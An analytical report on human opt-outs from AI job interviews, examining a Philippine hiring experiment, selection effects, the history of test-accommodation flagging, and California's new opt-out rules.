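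The experiment in the Philippines provides little evidence about these applicants. The jobs required fluent English, most applicants were between 20 and 30, and Jabarian and Henkel describe the Philippine accent as close to a typical American one. A voice agent that did well there might do worse with a candidate from Glasgow or someone whose speech has changed after a stroke.

An average can also hide the complete exclusion of a small group. Suppose the AI couldn't understand 2 percent of applicants and none of them received an offer. If the other 98 percent received offers 9.93 percent of the time, the overall rate would still be 9.73 percent, and the AI would look better than the recruiters.

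The problem would be hard to detect even in an experiment this large. A group making up two percent of applicants would include about 270 people assigned to a recruiter and 800 assigned to the AI. If 8.7 percent of those assigned to a recruiter received offers, the researchers would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the AI group's rate fell to about 3.6 percent. They would also need to know who these applicants were, and people may prefer not to tell an employer about a disability.

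Individual cases can reveal barriers that averages miss. The ACLU filed a complaint on behalf of a Deaf applicant who asked for human-generated captions. Its claims are unproven, but if they are right, the barrier was in the interview itself, and having a second person score the recording would not have removed it. Problems can also arise when every word is transcribed correctly. GPT-4o and Gemini, for example, scored Indian and British interview transcripts differently, apparently because of the language people used.

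Recruiters aren't neutral either. In Jabarian and Henkel's survey of applicants, 6 percent of those interviewed by a recruiter said they had felt discriminated against because of their gender, compared with 3.3 percent of those interviewed by the AI. Only 14 percent of recipients completed the survey, and it didn't establish whether applicants with strong accents or disabilities felt the same way. Waiting for enough of these applicants to apply could take years, so to find out, an employer would have to recruit them for a study, pay them for their time, and randomly assign those willing to a recruiter or the AI.

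## Who chooses the human assessor, and what does the choice reveal?

Jabarian and Henkel report in the 2025 version of their paper that 78 percent of the 13,079 applicants in the Philippine hiring experiment chose Anna, the AI voice agent, over a recruiter. If employers elsewhere saw the same pattern, Dana would belong to a sizeable minority. Any difference in ability between that minority and everyone else would be a selection effect.

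### How the company put the question

Among people who applied remotely, 82 percent chose the AI, compared with 69 percent of those who walked into a recruitment centre. Remote applicants chose on a web page, which told them that they could schedule a call with the AI at their convenience but would have to fit a human interview around the recruiter's availability. If they didn't choose in time, Anna phoned them, explained the process and asked which interviewer they wanted. In the centres, a recruiter asked applicants to choose. The share choosing the AI there rose from about half in the first week to between 72 and 78 percent in weeks seven to thirteen, perhaps because recruiters got used to offering it.

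Convenience probably explains part of the AI's popularity. Among remote applicants who had no choice of interviewer and went on to start a job, the median wait for a first interview attempt was about 8 hours with the AI and 12 with a recruiter. The mean waits were further apart, at 0.6 and 1.9 days, because a few people waited much longer for a recruiter. Recruiters then took longer to review the AI's interviews, which erased its lead, but applicants had no way of knowing that when they chose.

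Applicants' attitudes to AI mattered less than one might expect. Among those who thought AI would affect them positively at work, 77 percent chose the AI interviewer, compared with 65 percent of those who thought it would affect them negatively. These figures come from only 186 survey responses, but they suggest that many people who dislike AI in general will still take an AI interview that suits their schedule.

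Who ends up with a human assessor also depends on whether the employer asks people to choose. When the company offered a choice, 22 percent took the recruiter. When it assigned people to the AI without asking, 5 percent of the transcripts show the person refusing to continue. Some others may never have answered the call, but it seems most people who would pick a recruiter if asked will talk to an AI if nobody asks. An employer that puts both options on one page could therefore expect a large and mixed human track, while one that hides the opt-out behind a support icon would get a smaller group with stronger reasons for opting out. In Dana's pool of 300, 22 percent would be 66 people and 5 percent would be 15.

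### Were the people who chose a recruiter better?

Jabarian and Henkel measure quality with the English and analytical tests that applicants took after the interview, because the interviewer didn't mark those tests. Comparing all four groups shows more than comparing only the two that chose their interviewer.

| Average test score | Chose the AI | Assigned to the AI | Assigned to a recruiter | Chose a recruiter |
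|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language (out of 6) | 3.14 | 3.18 | 3.27 | 3.37 |
| Analytical (out of 100) | 47.5 | 48.7 | 49.2 | 49.8 |

People who chose the AI scored 0.23 points lower in language than people who chose a recruiter, and 2.2 points lower on the analytical test. But 0.09 of the language gap also appears between the two groups that had no choice. (The assigned groups' averages are slightly above those in the paper's main comparison, but the gap between them is the same.)

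About 0.09 points of the language gap can't come from choice and may reflect who reached the test. Only about a quarter of the applicants who made a choice have a test score. Recruiters may have screened out some weak applicants on the human track before the test, which would make that track look stronger even if nobody had chosen it. Subtracting the 0.09 leaves about 0.14 points, or 60 percent of the language gap, that could reflect who chose which track. On the analytical test, about 80 percent of the gap remains.

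The gap shrank again when Jabarian and Henkel controlled for gender, application source, earlier applications, engagement with the company's messages, week, recruiter, site and job. The difference between people who chose a recruiter and those who chose the AI fell by about a quarter, to 0.17 in language and 1.7 on the analytical test, and remained significant. Three of the four differences between choosers and people assigned to the same interviewer lost significance. In language, the lead of people who had chosen a recruiter fell from 0.10 to 0.04, and the deficit of those who had chosen the AI fell from 0.04 to 0.005.

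The adjusted figures are more useful to an employer, which already knows which site and job a person applied to. They suggest that the employer would learn very little about someone's English from the choice itself, and only slightly more about their analytical skill.

Even without adjustment, an applicant's choice of interviewer only weakly predicts their test scores, accounting for less than 1 percent of the variation in either one. The language gap of 0.23 points is roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. If language scores follow a bell curve, about 58 percent of the people who chose a recruiter would be in the top half of all applicants, compared with 48 percent of those who chose the AI.

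Stronger applicants leaned towards human recruiters, even though Jabarian and Henkel argue in the 2026 version that the AI was the more consistent interviewer. The reliability example would predict the opposite. These applicants may not have known which interviewer was more consistent, or they may have expected a person to warm to them. Some of the sorting may also have nothing to do with skill. *Better Together* (2025), a study of AI-assisted recruitment, found a pattern that fitted differences in motivation and in how hard people were looking for work, rather than ability alone. Someone who needs a job this week, for example, may take the first interview available.

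### Choice as a signal

In the working paper *Choice as Signal*, Jabarian and Reshidi build a model based on the experiment. As Chicago Booth summarises it, applicants in the model choose the interviewer with whom they expect to look stronger, so the firm can learn something about them from the choice. Who gains depends on whether the firm uses that information and whether applicants know that it does.

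In the first case, the firm lets applicants choose their interviewer but ignores the choice when deciding whom to hire. Suppose half of 1,000 applicants are strong. A strong applicant passes 90 percent of the time with the interviewer who suits them and 80 percent of the time with the other, while a weak applicant passes 30 and 10 percent of the time. If the firm assigns interviewers by coin flip, 85 percent of the strong and 20 percent of the weak applicants pass, and it makes 525 offers. If everyone picks the interviewer who suits them, it makes 600. Of the 75 extra offers, 25 go to strong applicants and 50 to weak ones. Applicants gain, and the firm loses if a weak hire costs it more than half of what a strong hire brings in. In the model, too, the firm hires more of both kinds and is worse off, while workers are better off.

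This assumes that the firm hires everyone who meets its standard. The company in the Philippines roughly did that, because its clients kept needing staff. Dana's employer has only three posts, so if a choice of interviewer helps one applicant get a job, another applicant loses it.

In the second case, the firm takes the choice into account without telling applicants. Suppose 30 percent of strong applicants and 15 percent of weak ones choose a recruiter. The human track then has 150 strong and 75 weak people, so someone on it is strong with a probability of 67 percent. The AI track has 350 strong and 425 weak people, which makes the probability 45 percent. (Overall, 22.5 percent choose a recruiter, about the same as in the experiment.)

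Suppose both interviewers are equally accurate. Strong applicants' scores average 0.5 and weak applicants' scores average −0.5, and each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The firm hires anyone who is more likely to be strong than weak. If it ignores which interviewer an applicant chose, the pass mark is 0 for everyone. If it uses the choice, then on these numbers the odds that someone on the human track is strong are two to one before the interview, and the pass mark falls to −0.69. On the AI track, the odds start slightly below even, and the pass mark rises to 0.19.

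| Chance of an offer | Firm ignores the choice | Firm uses the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, human track | 69% | 88% |
| Strong, AI track | 69% | 62% |
| Weak, human track | 31% | 58% |
| Weak, AI track | 31% | 24% |
| All strong applicants | 69% | 70% |
| All weak applicants | 31% | 29% |

The firm hires about four more strong applicants and seven fewer weak ones. This matches the model's second case, in which the firm and high-ability applicants gain and low-ability applicants lose. But the averages hide a much larger shift between tracks. Seven in ten strong applicants chose the AI, and their chance of an offer falls by seven percentage points. A weak applicant who chose a recruiter is now almost as likely to get an offer as a strong one who took the AI interview.

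In the third case, everyone knows that the choice counts. Weak applicants then have a reason to ask for a recruiter, because asking makes them look strong. If the share of weak applicants who ask rises from 15 to 25 percent, the probability that someone on the human track is strong drops from 67 to 55 percent. If it reaches 30 percent, the choice no longer distinguishes strong applicants from weak ones. In the model, some of the signal remains. The firm and strong applicants still gain slightly, and weak applicants still do worse than if the firm had assigned interviewers at random.

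The third case also has a drawback that would not appear in hiring figures. People who preferred the AI because they could speak to it at midnight have to weigh that convenience against how choosing it looks. If many of them switch, everyone waits longer for a recruiter, including people who can't use the AI at all.

### Should an employer use the choice?

An employer could reasonably say that it already draws conclusions from small pieces of behaviour. The company in the Philippines gave remote applicants an engagement score, with points for opening its messages and replying "Yes", and anyone below a threshold got no interview. If a recruiter may count an unopened message, it isn't obvious why they shouldn't count a preference for an interviewer. In the first case, ignoring the choice also leaves the firm with more hires who don't suit the job.

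The main objection is that the employer told candidates they could choose freely. Some employers, such as Clara.Works and Classet, promise not to hold the request against a candidate. An employer that makes this promise could use the choice as the firm in the second case does without literally breaking it, because Dana benefits from having asked. But Omar, who accepted the AI interview, faces a higher pass mark that nobody mentioned to him.

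The request is also an ambiguous signal, because people make it for very different reasons. Someone may ask for a recruiter because they interview well, because they stammer, or because they have no quiet room at home for a call. An employer that treats the request as a sign of confidence rewards all of them equally and penalises anyone who took the AI interview because they work nights.

The signal may also reverse in another job. If 15 percent of strong applicants and 30 percent of weak ones asked for a recruiter, only 33 percent of the people on the human track would be strong, and the same reasoning would count against Dana. An employer can't know which situation it is in without testing people from both tracks, and once it has their results it has little need for the signal.

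If recruiters score the same performance half a point higher than the AI does, an employer can defend converting the scores to correct for that difference. Lowering Omar's score because people who choose the AI tend to be weaker is harder to defend, since it judges him by other people's performance. An employer that equalises the two groups' average scores or pass rates will unintentionally mix the two adjustments.

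Recruiters who decide to ignore a candidate's choice will find that hard if the file is tagged "Requested by human". In the experiment, recruiters handling remote applications could not tell whether a person had chosen their interviewer or been assigned one, because the company had also assigned people to both interviewers at random. Recruiters in the walk-in centres did know, because they had asked applicants to choose. An employer could copy the remote arrangement by sending a few randomly chosen applicants to recruiters and leaving the reason off every file. Those applicants would also give the employer the comparison group it needs to separate mode effects from selection effects.

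Chicago Booth suggests that policies to protect vulnerable applicants might limit how firms use personal data or require firms to assign interviewers arbitrarily. Arbitrary assignment would completely remove the signal from an applicant's choice, but applicants could no longer opt out.

### Choosing exam questions and withholding scores

Exam boards met a version of this problem when they let students choose which questions to answer. Suppose 60 students answer question A and average 12 out of 20, while 40 answer question B and average 14. Question B may be easier, or better students may have chosen it. The problem grows with the number of questions, because an exam on which students answer any three of five is in effect ten different exams.

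*On Examinee Choice in Educational Testing* (1994), by the psychometricians Howard Wainer and David Thissen, examines the practice of letting students choose which exam questions to answer. To put the questions on one scale, an exam board has to know how students would have done on the questions they avoided, and the exam results can't show that. Students also don't always pick the question on which they would score highest, so their marks partly reflect how well they choose. An exam board that assumes everyone chose wisely will adjust for difficulty incorrectly.

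Similarly, nobody knows how Dana would have done with the AI, and she may have been wrong to think a recruiter would suit her better. The remedies are also similar. An exam board can make some questions compulsory, much as an employer can give everyone a common task. It can also pay a sample of students to answer both A and B. The two cases differ in what avoidance reveals. A history student who avoids the question on the Reformation may know less about it, which the exam is supposed to measure. An applicant who avoids the AI has not revealed a gap in anything the employer wants to measure, unless the job involves talking to software.

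Test-optional admissions, in which university applicants decide whether to submit their SAT or ACT scores, come closer to the model. If the university treats a missing score as average, everyone with a below-average score does better by withholding it. If it assumes that missing scores are low, applicants with middling scores should submit theirs. Those who still withhold are then weaker applicants, so a missing score looks even worse. In theory this continues until almost everyone submits.

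Real applicants don't all reason this way. Dartmouth College brought back its test requirement in 2024 after its own researchers found that some disadvantaged applicants had withheld scores that would have helped them. These applicants had presumably compared their scores with the college's typical ones, not knowing that admissions officers consider a score in the context of the applicant's school. Offering a choice can therefore hurt people who know less about how an institution uses it, even when the institution means well.

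A university can ask admitted students for the scores they withheld and check how it treated them. An employer can't run this check on people who opted out of an AI interview, because they have no scores from it.

### People who leave

An employer that compares only its two tracks will miss the people who take neither. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, measured how many applicants drop out. They advertised real jobs for programmers, web designers and content creators in the United States and received 3,296 applications. They randomly assigned some applicants to record answers to interview questions on a platform with no interviewer present, others to a live online interview, and a control group to no interview at this stage.

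Recorded interviews cut the share of applicants who continued by 45 percentage points (about 53 percent) compared with the control group, and live interviews cut it by 17 points (20 percent). These figures imply that about 85 percent of the control group continued, compared with 68 percent of those offered a live interview and 40 percent of those asked for a recording. The live group had only 94 people, so its figure could be off by nine or ten points, but it would still be well above the recorded group's.

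Recorded interviews significantly deterred even the most qualified applicants, and women were 5.1 points less likely than men to complete one. In a separate experiment, more than 600 people who had shown interest in the jobs read descriptions of the process. They believed that employers invite more candidates to recorded interviews than to live ones, which made the competition look tougher, and they considered recorded interviews less fair.

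Avery and colleagues divided the recorded interviews into four versions, by audio or video and by whether an AI or a person would evaluate them. The 53 percent figure covers all four, so it does not measure aversion to AI. An employer that replaces a recruiter with a conversational agent like Anna might lose far fewer people, since Anna responds to them.

The AI tool might have favoured some of the people who left. It scored women and applicants from underrepresented racial minorities higher than human evaluators did, and shortlists based on its scores had over 10 percentage points more women. But only 1,019 of the 2,535 people asked to record an interview have an evaluated one. Women's greater reluctance to record an interview would offset some of their advantage before scoring began.

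Simply telling people that AI will be used can also drive them away. *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation*, a Stanford working paper, reports an experiment that randomly varied what 4,562 jobseekers were told about how they would be matched with employers. Those told that AI would do the matching were about a quarter less likely to participate than those told that a person would, or told nothing. The response varied with people's expectations of AI, including the quality of the match, the information it would use and the number of competitors they would face. These patterns were strongest among people with a background in science or technology, so unfamiliarity with AI can't be the whole explanation.

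That experiment concerned matching, and AI interviews might deter people more or less. Still, applicants can't opt out of AI unless the employer tells them about it, and some will leave when they hear. The researchers distinguish attitudes to AI, which may fade, from possibly lasting reactions to what AI actually changes, such as the number of competitors.

Burleigh reports that in a survey by the software vendor Greenhouse, 38 percent of candidates said they had dropped out when an employer required an AI interview, and another 12 percent said they would. Greenhouse's chief people officer, Sharawn Tipton, blames bad experiences with poorly run AI and advises employers to offer a human interviewer as an option. The advice may be sound, but Greenhouse has a product to sell, and the survey relies on self-reports.

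The 38 percent also doesn't mean that an employer will lose 38 percent of its applicants. The refusal rate in the Philippine transcripts was 5 percent, and someone with a 5 percent chance of walking out of any one AI interview would have a 40 percent chance of walking out of at least one in ten. The two figures come from different countries and different kinds of applicant, but they don't contradict each other.

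None of these studies tested whether offering a human interviewer keeps people who would otherwise leave. An employer could test this by mentioning the option prominently in a random half of its invitations and in the small print of the rest, then counting how many people in each half complete an interview with either the AI or a human. If the prominent offer raises the total, some of the people who chose a human would otherwise have left. If the total stays the same and only the number choosing a human rises, the offer has mostly moved people who would otherwise have taken the AI interview.

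## What did testing learn from giving some people a different version of an exam?

For decades, testing organisations have given most people an exam under standard conditions and others the exam in Braille, with a reader or with extra time. Universities and licensing boards then compare the results. Test makers have had to decide who should get a different version, and whether to tell the people who use the scores who took one. An employer that lets applicants opt out of AI evaluation has to make similar decisions.

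### Accommodations and modifications

*Testing Accommodations for Students with Disabilities* (Lovett, 2025) explains that doing well on a test takes both target skills, which the test is meant to measure, and access skills, which a person needs to take the test at all, such as seeing the page or holding a pencil. A school can have someone read a history exam aloud to a student with poor eyesight, because the exam measures knowledge of history. Reading a reading test aloud would probably change what the test measures, according to *Validity Issues in Accommodating NAEP Reading Tests*, although extra time may be acceptable.

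The 2014 edition of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the American testing profession's shared rules, defines an accommodation as a change that keeps scores comparable and a modification as one that doesn't. Lovett uses "accommodation" for both, because testers often don't know whether the scores are still comparable.

Whether a change removes a barrier or alters what the test measures depends on the construct. If Dana is hard of hearing, captions remove a barrier to understanding the interviewer's questions. An employer might reply that the job consists of phone calls, so understanding speech is a target skill. Dana could answer that she would use captions on the job too. The employer should decide whether the job requires understanding speech without captions before anyone asks for them, or it may be tempted to define the job in a way that rules them out.

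In 1994 the measurement specialist S. E. Phillips proposed five questions to ask before changing standard test conditions. In Lovett's updated version, the tester asks whether the change would alter the test's reliability or other statistical properties, and whether it would make the test a worse measure of the target skills. The tester also asks whether the change would raise the scores of people without disabilities, whether the test taker could adapt to standard conditions, and whether the process for deciding is reliable and valid.

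If someone requested extra time on a certification exam for health workers, the testing body would look for studies comparing standard and extended-time scores, ask practitioners whether speed matters in the job, and check the applicant's records for evidence that they need the extra time rather than merely prefer it. Lovett calls a change that only makes the test more pleasant a "comfort measure", which administrators may refuse, and argues that many changes described as accommodations are comfort measures.

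### Who should benefit from an accommodation?

Phillips's question about people without disabilities became known as the interaction hypothesis, which holds that a proper accommodation raises the scores only of people who need it. Braille easily fits this hypothesis, since a sighted person gains nothing from it. A weaker version, called differential boost, allows everyone to gain as long as people with disabilities gain more.

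Sireci, Li and Scarpati reviewed the evidence for the US National Research Council in *The Effects of Test Accommodation on Test Performance*, a version of which appeared in a journal in 2005. Results varied widely because the studies covered different accommodations and very different students. The most consistent finding was that extra time helped students with disabilities more than it helped others. The table gives some of the reported gains in standard deviations.

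| Accommodation | Students with disabilities | Other students |
|---|---|---|
| Extra time, pooled from several studies | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| State maths test read aloud | 0.76 | −0.20 |
| National maths test read aloud | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| Four school tests read aloud, one of them in reading | about 0.75 | about 0.50 |

Only the state maths test fits the interaction hypothesis. Elsewhere both groups gained, and Sireci and colleagues proposed revising the hypothesis.

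The figures for extra time show why the weaker version is harder to defend. If only students with disabilities get extra time, they gain an average of 0.37 standard deviations on everyone else. Other students would have gained 0.30 from the same extra time, so only 0.07 is specific to the disability. The extra time may be an advantage, or the time limit may slightly lower everyone's scores, so that the extended-time scores are the accurate ones. In either case, students without extra time are competing at a disadvantage.

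Students who took the SAT twice provide another estimate. Those with learning disabilities who had standard time first and extra time second gained 45 points in verbal and 38 in maths. Non-disabled students who had standard time on both tests gained 13 and 12, so the extra time seems to have added about 32 points in verbal and 26 in maths. In a separate study, ETS, which ran the SAT for the College Board, estimated that extra time would give non-disabled students no more than about 10 points in verbal and 20 in maths. That leaves a gain of about 22 points in verbal, but only 6 in maths, specific to students with learning disabilities. These figures may be too high, because students who asked for extra time after a disappointing first score would probably have improved a little more than others anyway.

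A randomised experiment avoids that problem. In *The Impact of Extended Time on SAT Test Performance* (2005), Mandinach, Bridgeman and colleagues analysed 1,929 high-school students who took SAT sections under randomly assigned time limits. Of these students, 264 had a learning disability or an attention disorder. Among non-disabled students with middling scores on an earlier test, time and a half with separately timed sections added about 43 points in maths and 29 in verbal. Students with low earlier scores gained almost nothing. Middling and strong students did no better with double time than with time and a half.

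Time and a half added 5 raw points in maths for students with disabilities whose earlier scores were middling or high, compared with 4.2 for non-disabled students with middling earlier scores. But each condition had only about 30 of these students with disabilities, so their gain was not statistically significant. The experiment clearly shows that extra time helps many people without a disability, but it can't show whether students with disabilities gain more.

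When an accommodation helps nearly everyone, who gets it matters a great deal. A Section 504 plan is a school's formal record of a student's accommodations. Lovett cites a New York Times analysis in which 5.8 percent of students in the richest 1 percent of schools had a plan, compared with 1.5 percent in the poorest 1 percent. Teachers may also misjudge who should get accommodations. In one study that Sireci and colleagues review, teachers recommended them for more students than the test results justified.

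### Do accommodated scores predict as well?

If extra time only removes a barrier, an SAT score earned with it should predict the same university grades as an equal score earned without it. If extra time inflates scores, students who had it should get lower university grades than their scores predict, which researchers call over-prediction.

In College Board research, men with learning disabilities who had extra time on the SAT earned first-year university grades 0.21 standard deviations below those predicted from their scores, while women's grades were only 0.02 below (Gregg, Mather and colleagues, 2002, *The Flagging Test Scores of Individuals with Disabilities*). When the researchers also used high-school grades, the predictions for men were accurate and women did better than predicted (Laitusis, Mandinach and Camara, 2002, *Predictive Validity of SAT I Reasoning Test for Test-Takers with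 Learning Disabilities*). But Sireci and colleagues note that SAT scores also correlated less strongly with university grades for students with extra time. A university could therefore predict these students' grades accurately on average and still rank them less accurately than other students.

Results from the MCAT, the American medical-school entrance exam, seem more worrying. A 2015 study compared 449 medical students who had extra time on the MCAT with 76,262 who took it under standard conditions. In the extra-time group, 82 percent passed the first part of the medical licensing exam on their first attempt, compared with 94 percent of the others. Within four years, 67 percent had graduated, compared with 86 percent of the others. The gaps remained after the researchers adjusted for MCAT scores and undergraduate grades.

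Weiner, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The myth that slow test‐takers are worse students*, object that the researchers didn't know who had also received extra time on the licensing exam. One of the four had led a survey of medical schools, which found that the examiners turned down requests for accommodations from more than half of the applicants who had them at medical school. More than a third of those refused then failed the exam.

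If half of applicants for accommodations are refused and a third of those refused fail, about 17 percent of all applicants fail, even if all the others pass. In the 2015 study, 18 percent of the extra-time group failed. Refusals could therefore account for most of the gap, but the survey covered different students, so this does not prove that refusals caused it.

Gregg and colleagues had made the same objection to the SAT research, which didn't record whether students had extra time on their college exams. An employer that checks its interviews against later job performance can make this mistake too. Suppose Dana opts out because speech software mishears her, a recruiter hires her, and the employer then uses speech software to rate her calls. Her low ratings will make the recruiter's judgment look too generous.

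Lindstrom (2006) analysed the SAT results of 4,952 people, some with extra time and some without, using a method closely related to differential item functioning (DIF) analysis. Each question was about equally hard for both groups and reflected the underlying skill about equally well, so there was no real evidence that the scores needed a different interpretation. But the analysis matched people on the test itself, so if extra time had made every question easier by the same amount, the people who had it would have looked more able.

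### The fight over flagging

ETS used to flag scores obtained with extra time, marking them so that anyone using the scores could see they were obtained under non-standard conditions. Mark Breimhorst, who was born without hands, took the GMAT, a business-school entrance exam, with extra time, and in 1999 he sued ETS over the practice. Two disability organisations joined the case. They argued that a flag revealed a disability and discouraged people from asking for accommodations. The judge called the flag a "scarlet letter", according to *Breimhorst v. ETS* (2002) by Disability Rights Advocates, which represented the plaintiffs.

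The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Breimhorst v. Educational Testing Service* shows that in March 2000 the judge dismissed one claim under the Americans with Disabilities Act but let another go ahead, along with several under other laws. ETS settled in December. It agreed to stop flagging scores on the GMAT and some other tests, and to let an expert panel consider flagging on the SAT and the College Board's other exams.

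The panel voted four to two against flagging. The College Board then settled in 2002, without admitting liability, and agreed that from October 2003 it would stop flagging scores earned with extra time. The plaintiffs kept their claims about flags for "changes in construct" under the settlement, which Disability Rights Advocates posted as *Settlement Agreement and Full and Final Release of Claims* (2012). The makers of the ACT, the SAT's rival, announced the same policy two weeks after the College Board did, according to Education Next's *Disabling the SAT*.

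The Law School Admission Council, which runs the law-school entrance exam, the LSAT, kept marking extended-time scores, so California sued it and the federal government joined the case. In 2014, under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Consent Decree*, the council agreed to stop permanently and to put the same information on every candidate's score report. It also agreed to accept proof that another admissions exam had already granted a candidate extra time, up to double time, instead of demanding new medical evidence. The council paid $7.73 million in penalties and damages, and over 6,000 people would be compensated, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Law School Admission Council Agrees to Systemic Reforms and $7.73 Million Payment*. The compensation was for people who had requested accommodations, and none of the money was for marking scores.

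In 2020 ACT agreed to pay a larger settlement, $16 million, over a different kind of disclosure, telling colleges about students' disabilities, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Testing company ACT flagged students’ disabilities to colleges* (2020). The class included more than 65,000 people, according to Disability Scoop's *Test Maker To Pay $16 Million For Divulging Students’ Disabilities*. ACT denied wrongdoing, as ETS, the College Board and the Law School Admission Council had done. All of these cases ended in settlements, so none produced a final ruling on whether flagging extra time is illegal.

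### What a flag tells its reader

The panel had to apply a rule from the 1999 edition of the *Standards*. Under that rule, testers should not flag scores if there is credible evidence that scores from the two conditions are comparable. Without such evidence, they should tell users what changed, where the law allows it.

The majority, in a report by Gregg and colleagues, found the evidence mixed. They argued that the College Board did not claim to measure speed, so a time limit that lowered some students' scores was a source of error. They also pointed out that nobody flagged the scores of African American men, even though the SAT over-predicted their grades by 0.22 standard deviations, about as much as it did for men with learning disabilities.

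In Education Next, Miriam Kurtzig Freedman argued for flagging scores from nonstandard tests. She wrote that a flag describes the test, not the student, and rejected a comparison with African American men because they had taken the standard test. She also thought the panel's majority had reversed the burden of proof. When the panel's two psychometricians were asked whether the scores were comparable, Robert Brennan said no and Stephen Sireci was not sure. Freedman argued that, under the rule, their answers should have settled the matter. Sireci voted to end flagging anyway, partly because the rule doesn't define credible evidence. According to press reports, 79 percent of admissions officers opposed ending flagging.

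Freedman was right about the rule, but a flag is useful only if its reader knows how to respond to it. On the College Board's figures, an admissions officer would have slightly discounted the scores of men who had extra time and left women's scores alone. The flag didn't explain this, and an officer who discounted every flagged score would have penalised women, about 40 percent of the group, for an error that hardly affected them. The College Board flagged only extra time, and most students who received it had learning disabilities, so whatever the flag's purpose, it indicated that a student probably had one.

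Removing the flag also carried a risk. Even while the College Board was flagging scores, the share of SAT takers with accommodations rose from 0.5 percent in 1987 to 2 percent in 2001, and their average maths score rose by 0.4 standard deviations. Samuel Abrams, writing alongside Freedman, took this as a sign that the newer recipients needed the help less. It might also mean that able students with learning disabilities had become more willing to ask for accommodations. Freedman expected wealthy families to shop for diagnoses once the flag was gone. Education Week (2002) reported that the College Board's president, Gaston Caperton, acknowledged similar worries among school counsellors and admissions directors and promised to review requests rigorously.

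### Extra time for everyone

Weiner and colleagues recommend giving every candidate in medical exams double time, the usual maximum accommodation. Nobody would then need a diagnosis to get extra time, and students who avoid asking for it because of stigma or cost would no longer be at a disadvantage. Weiner and colleagues would keep time limits for practical tests of tasks such as treating a cardiac arrest.

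In Education Next's *Support Builds For Making the SAT Untimed For Everyone*, Gregory Cizek, a professor of educational measurement, defends time limits on admissions tests because university work has deadlines too. Ruth Colker, a law professor who favours an untimed or extended SAT, argues in the same article that test makers should have to show that a strict limit makes the scores more valid. The experiment by Mandinach and colleagues suggests that time and a half might be enough on the SAT. It also suggests that middling students would gain most and weak students almost nothing, so the gap between them would widen.

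Freedman suggested letting any student choose between a timed test without a flag and a longer one with a flag, so that the flag would no longer identify a student as disabled. Of all the proposals, this one is closest to an opt-out from AI, and it shows how much an open choice protects people with disabilities.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants have a disability that makes an AI interview harder, and 60 of them ask for a human interviewer, as do 90 of the other 900. If the employer tags the files of everyone who asks, 40 percent of the tagged applicants have such a disability, compared with about 5 percent of the rest. If only people with such a disability could ask, every tagged applicant would have one. Letting everyone ask makes the tag a weaker sign of disability, but it is still a sign, and a stronger one when fewer people ask for other reasons.

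### From extra time to opting out of AI

An accommodation responds to a documented need, whereas employers such as those using Clara let anyone opt out without giving a reason. By Lovett's standards, a request from someone who simply dislikes AI interviews is a comfort measure. But the usual reason for restricting accommodations is weaker here. Nearly every SAT taker would accept extra time, while 78 percent of the applicants in the Philippine experiment who had a choice picked the AI. Applicants there also did slightly better on average with the AI, so employers have little reason to expect people to fake a diagnosis to get a human interviewer. Requiring documents would also favour applicants who can afford them.

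The interaction hypothesis is still a useful test when the change is a human interviewer instead of extra time. An employer could ask whether people who stammer gain more from a human interviewer than other applicants do. If they do, and the job doesn't depend on fluent speech, the AI interview contains a barrier that the employer should remove. If everyone gains equally, the human interviewers are probably more lenient, and the problem is with the scores rather than access.

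A student who gets extra time usually answers the same questions as everyone else and is scored with the same answer key. When Dana opts out, a recruiter replaces the AI as both interviewer and judge, and may ask different follow-up questions and value different things. In Phillips's terms, the employer would have to show that this change doesn't alter the skills being measured, and it has no answer key to use as evidence.

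The SAT's experts had data on thousands of extended-time scores, all marked in the standard way, and still couldn't agree that they were comparable with standard-time scores. An employer with 15 opt-outs, scored by a different judge, has far less reason to claim that its two tracks are comparable. Under the 1999 rule, it should therefore tell the hiring manager how each score was produced. It could avoid singling Dana out by following the Law School Admission Council's decree and putting the same field on every file, showing who or what interviewed and scored the applicant but not why. The hiring manager could still guess that Dana had asked for a person, unless the employer also sent some applicants to recruiters at random, as the company in the Philippines did.

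Offering applicants a human evaluator may help even those who never ask for one. Researchers have used computer records from a US national school assessment to see which students used the extra time they received, and two studies found no strong evidence that using it raised final scores among the students they examined. Suk and Park (2026), in *Causal Mediation and Functional Outcome Analysis with Process Data*, note that receiving extra time may help even students who finish early, for instance by reducing anxiety. They developed a method that separates the effect of having the time from the effect of using it. An applicant who knows that she can switch to a person may similarly be calmer with the AI. If an employer mentions the option prominently to a random half of its applicants to see whether fewer of them leave, it could also compare how well the two halves do.

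Some people would not need to switch if the AI interview were better designed. Just as an exam board can give everyone a generous time limit, an employer can offer all applicants captions, let them repeat a question, and set the software to wait longer before it treats a pause as the end of an answer. These changes would help someone who reads captions or speaks slowly, but not someone who objects to being judged by software at all.

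## What does a right to a human evaluator guarantee, and what is it for?

From 1 January 2027, many businesses in California will have to let people opt out of important decisions that software makes without a person. If Dana applies for a job at one of them and asks for a human recruiter, the law may entitle her to one. She would also want to know whether the recruiter has to judge her as accurately as the AI would have, and whether a score of 7 from the recruiter has to mean the same as a 7 from the AI. Lawmakers in California, Colorado, New York City, the UK and the European Union have written rules about who must look at a case, but hardly any of these rules set a standard for how good that person's judgment must be or how it must compare with the software's.

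### California's opt-out

Section 7221 of the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) lets people opt out of automated "significant decisions" about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. It applies only when software replaces human judgment, so a business doesn't have to offer the opt-out if a person who understands the output reviews it along with other relevant information and has the authority to decide differently. The section therefore covers an employer whose software rejects every interviewee who scores below 6, but not one whose recruiter properly considers each of those interviews before anyone is rejected. It also doesn't cover government bodies or many non-profit organisations, so it doesn't apply to a state university even though the list of significant decisions includes university admission.

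Opting out should be easy. The business must offer at least two ways to ask, and it can't make Dana open an account first. If she asks before the software has processed her data, the business must not start processing it. If she asks later, it must stop within 15 business days and tell its suppliers to stop too. It may let her refuse some uses of the software and accept others, such as accepting an AI interview but refusing an AI score, as long as it also gives her a single option to refuse them all.

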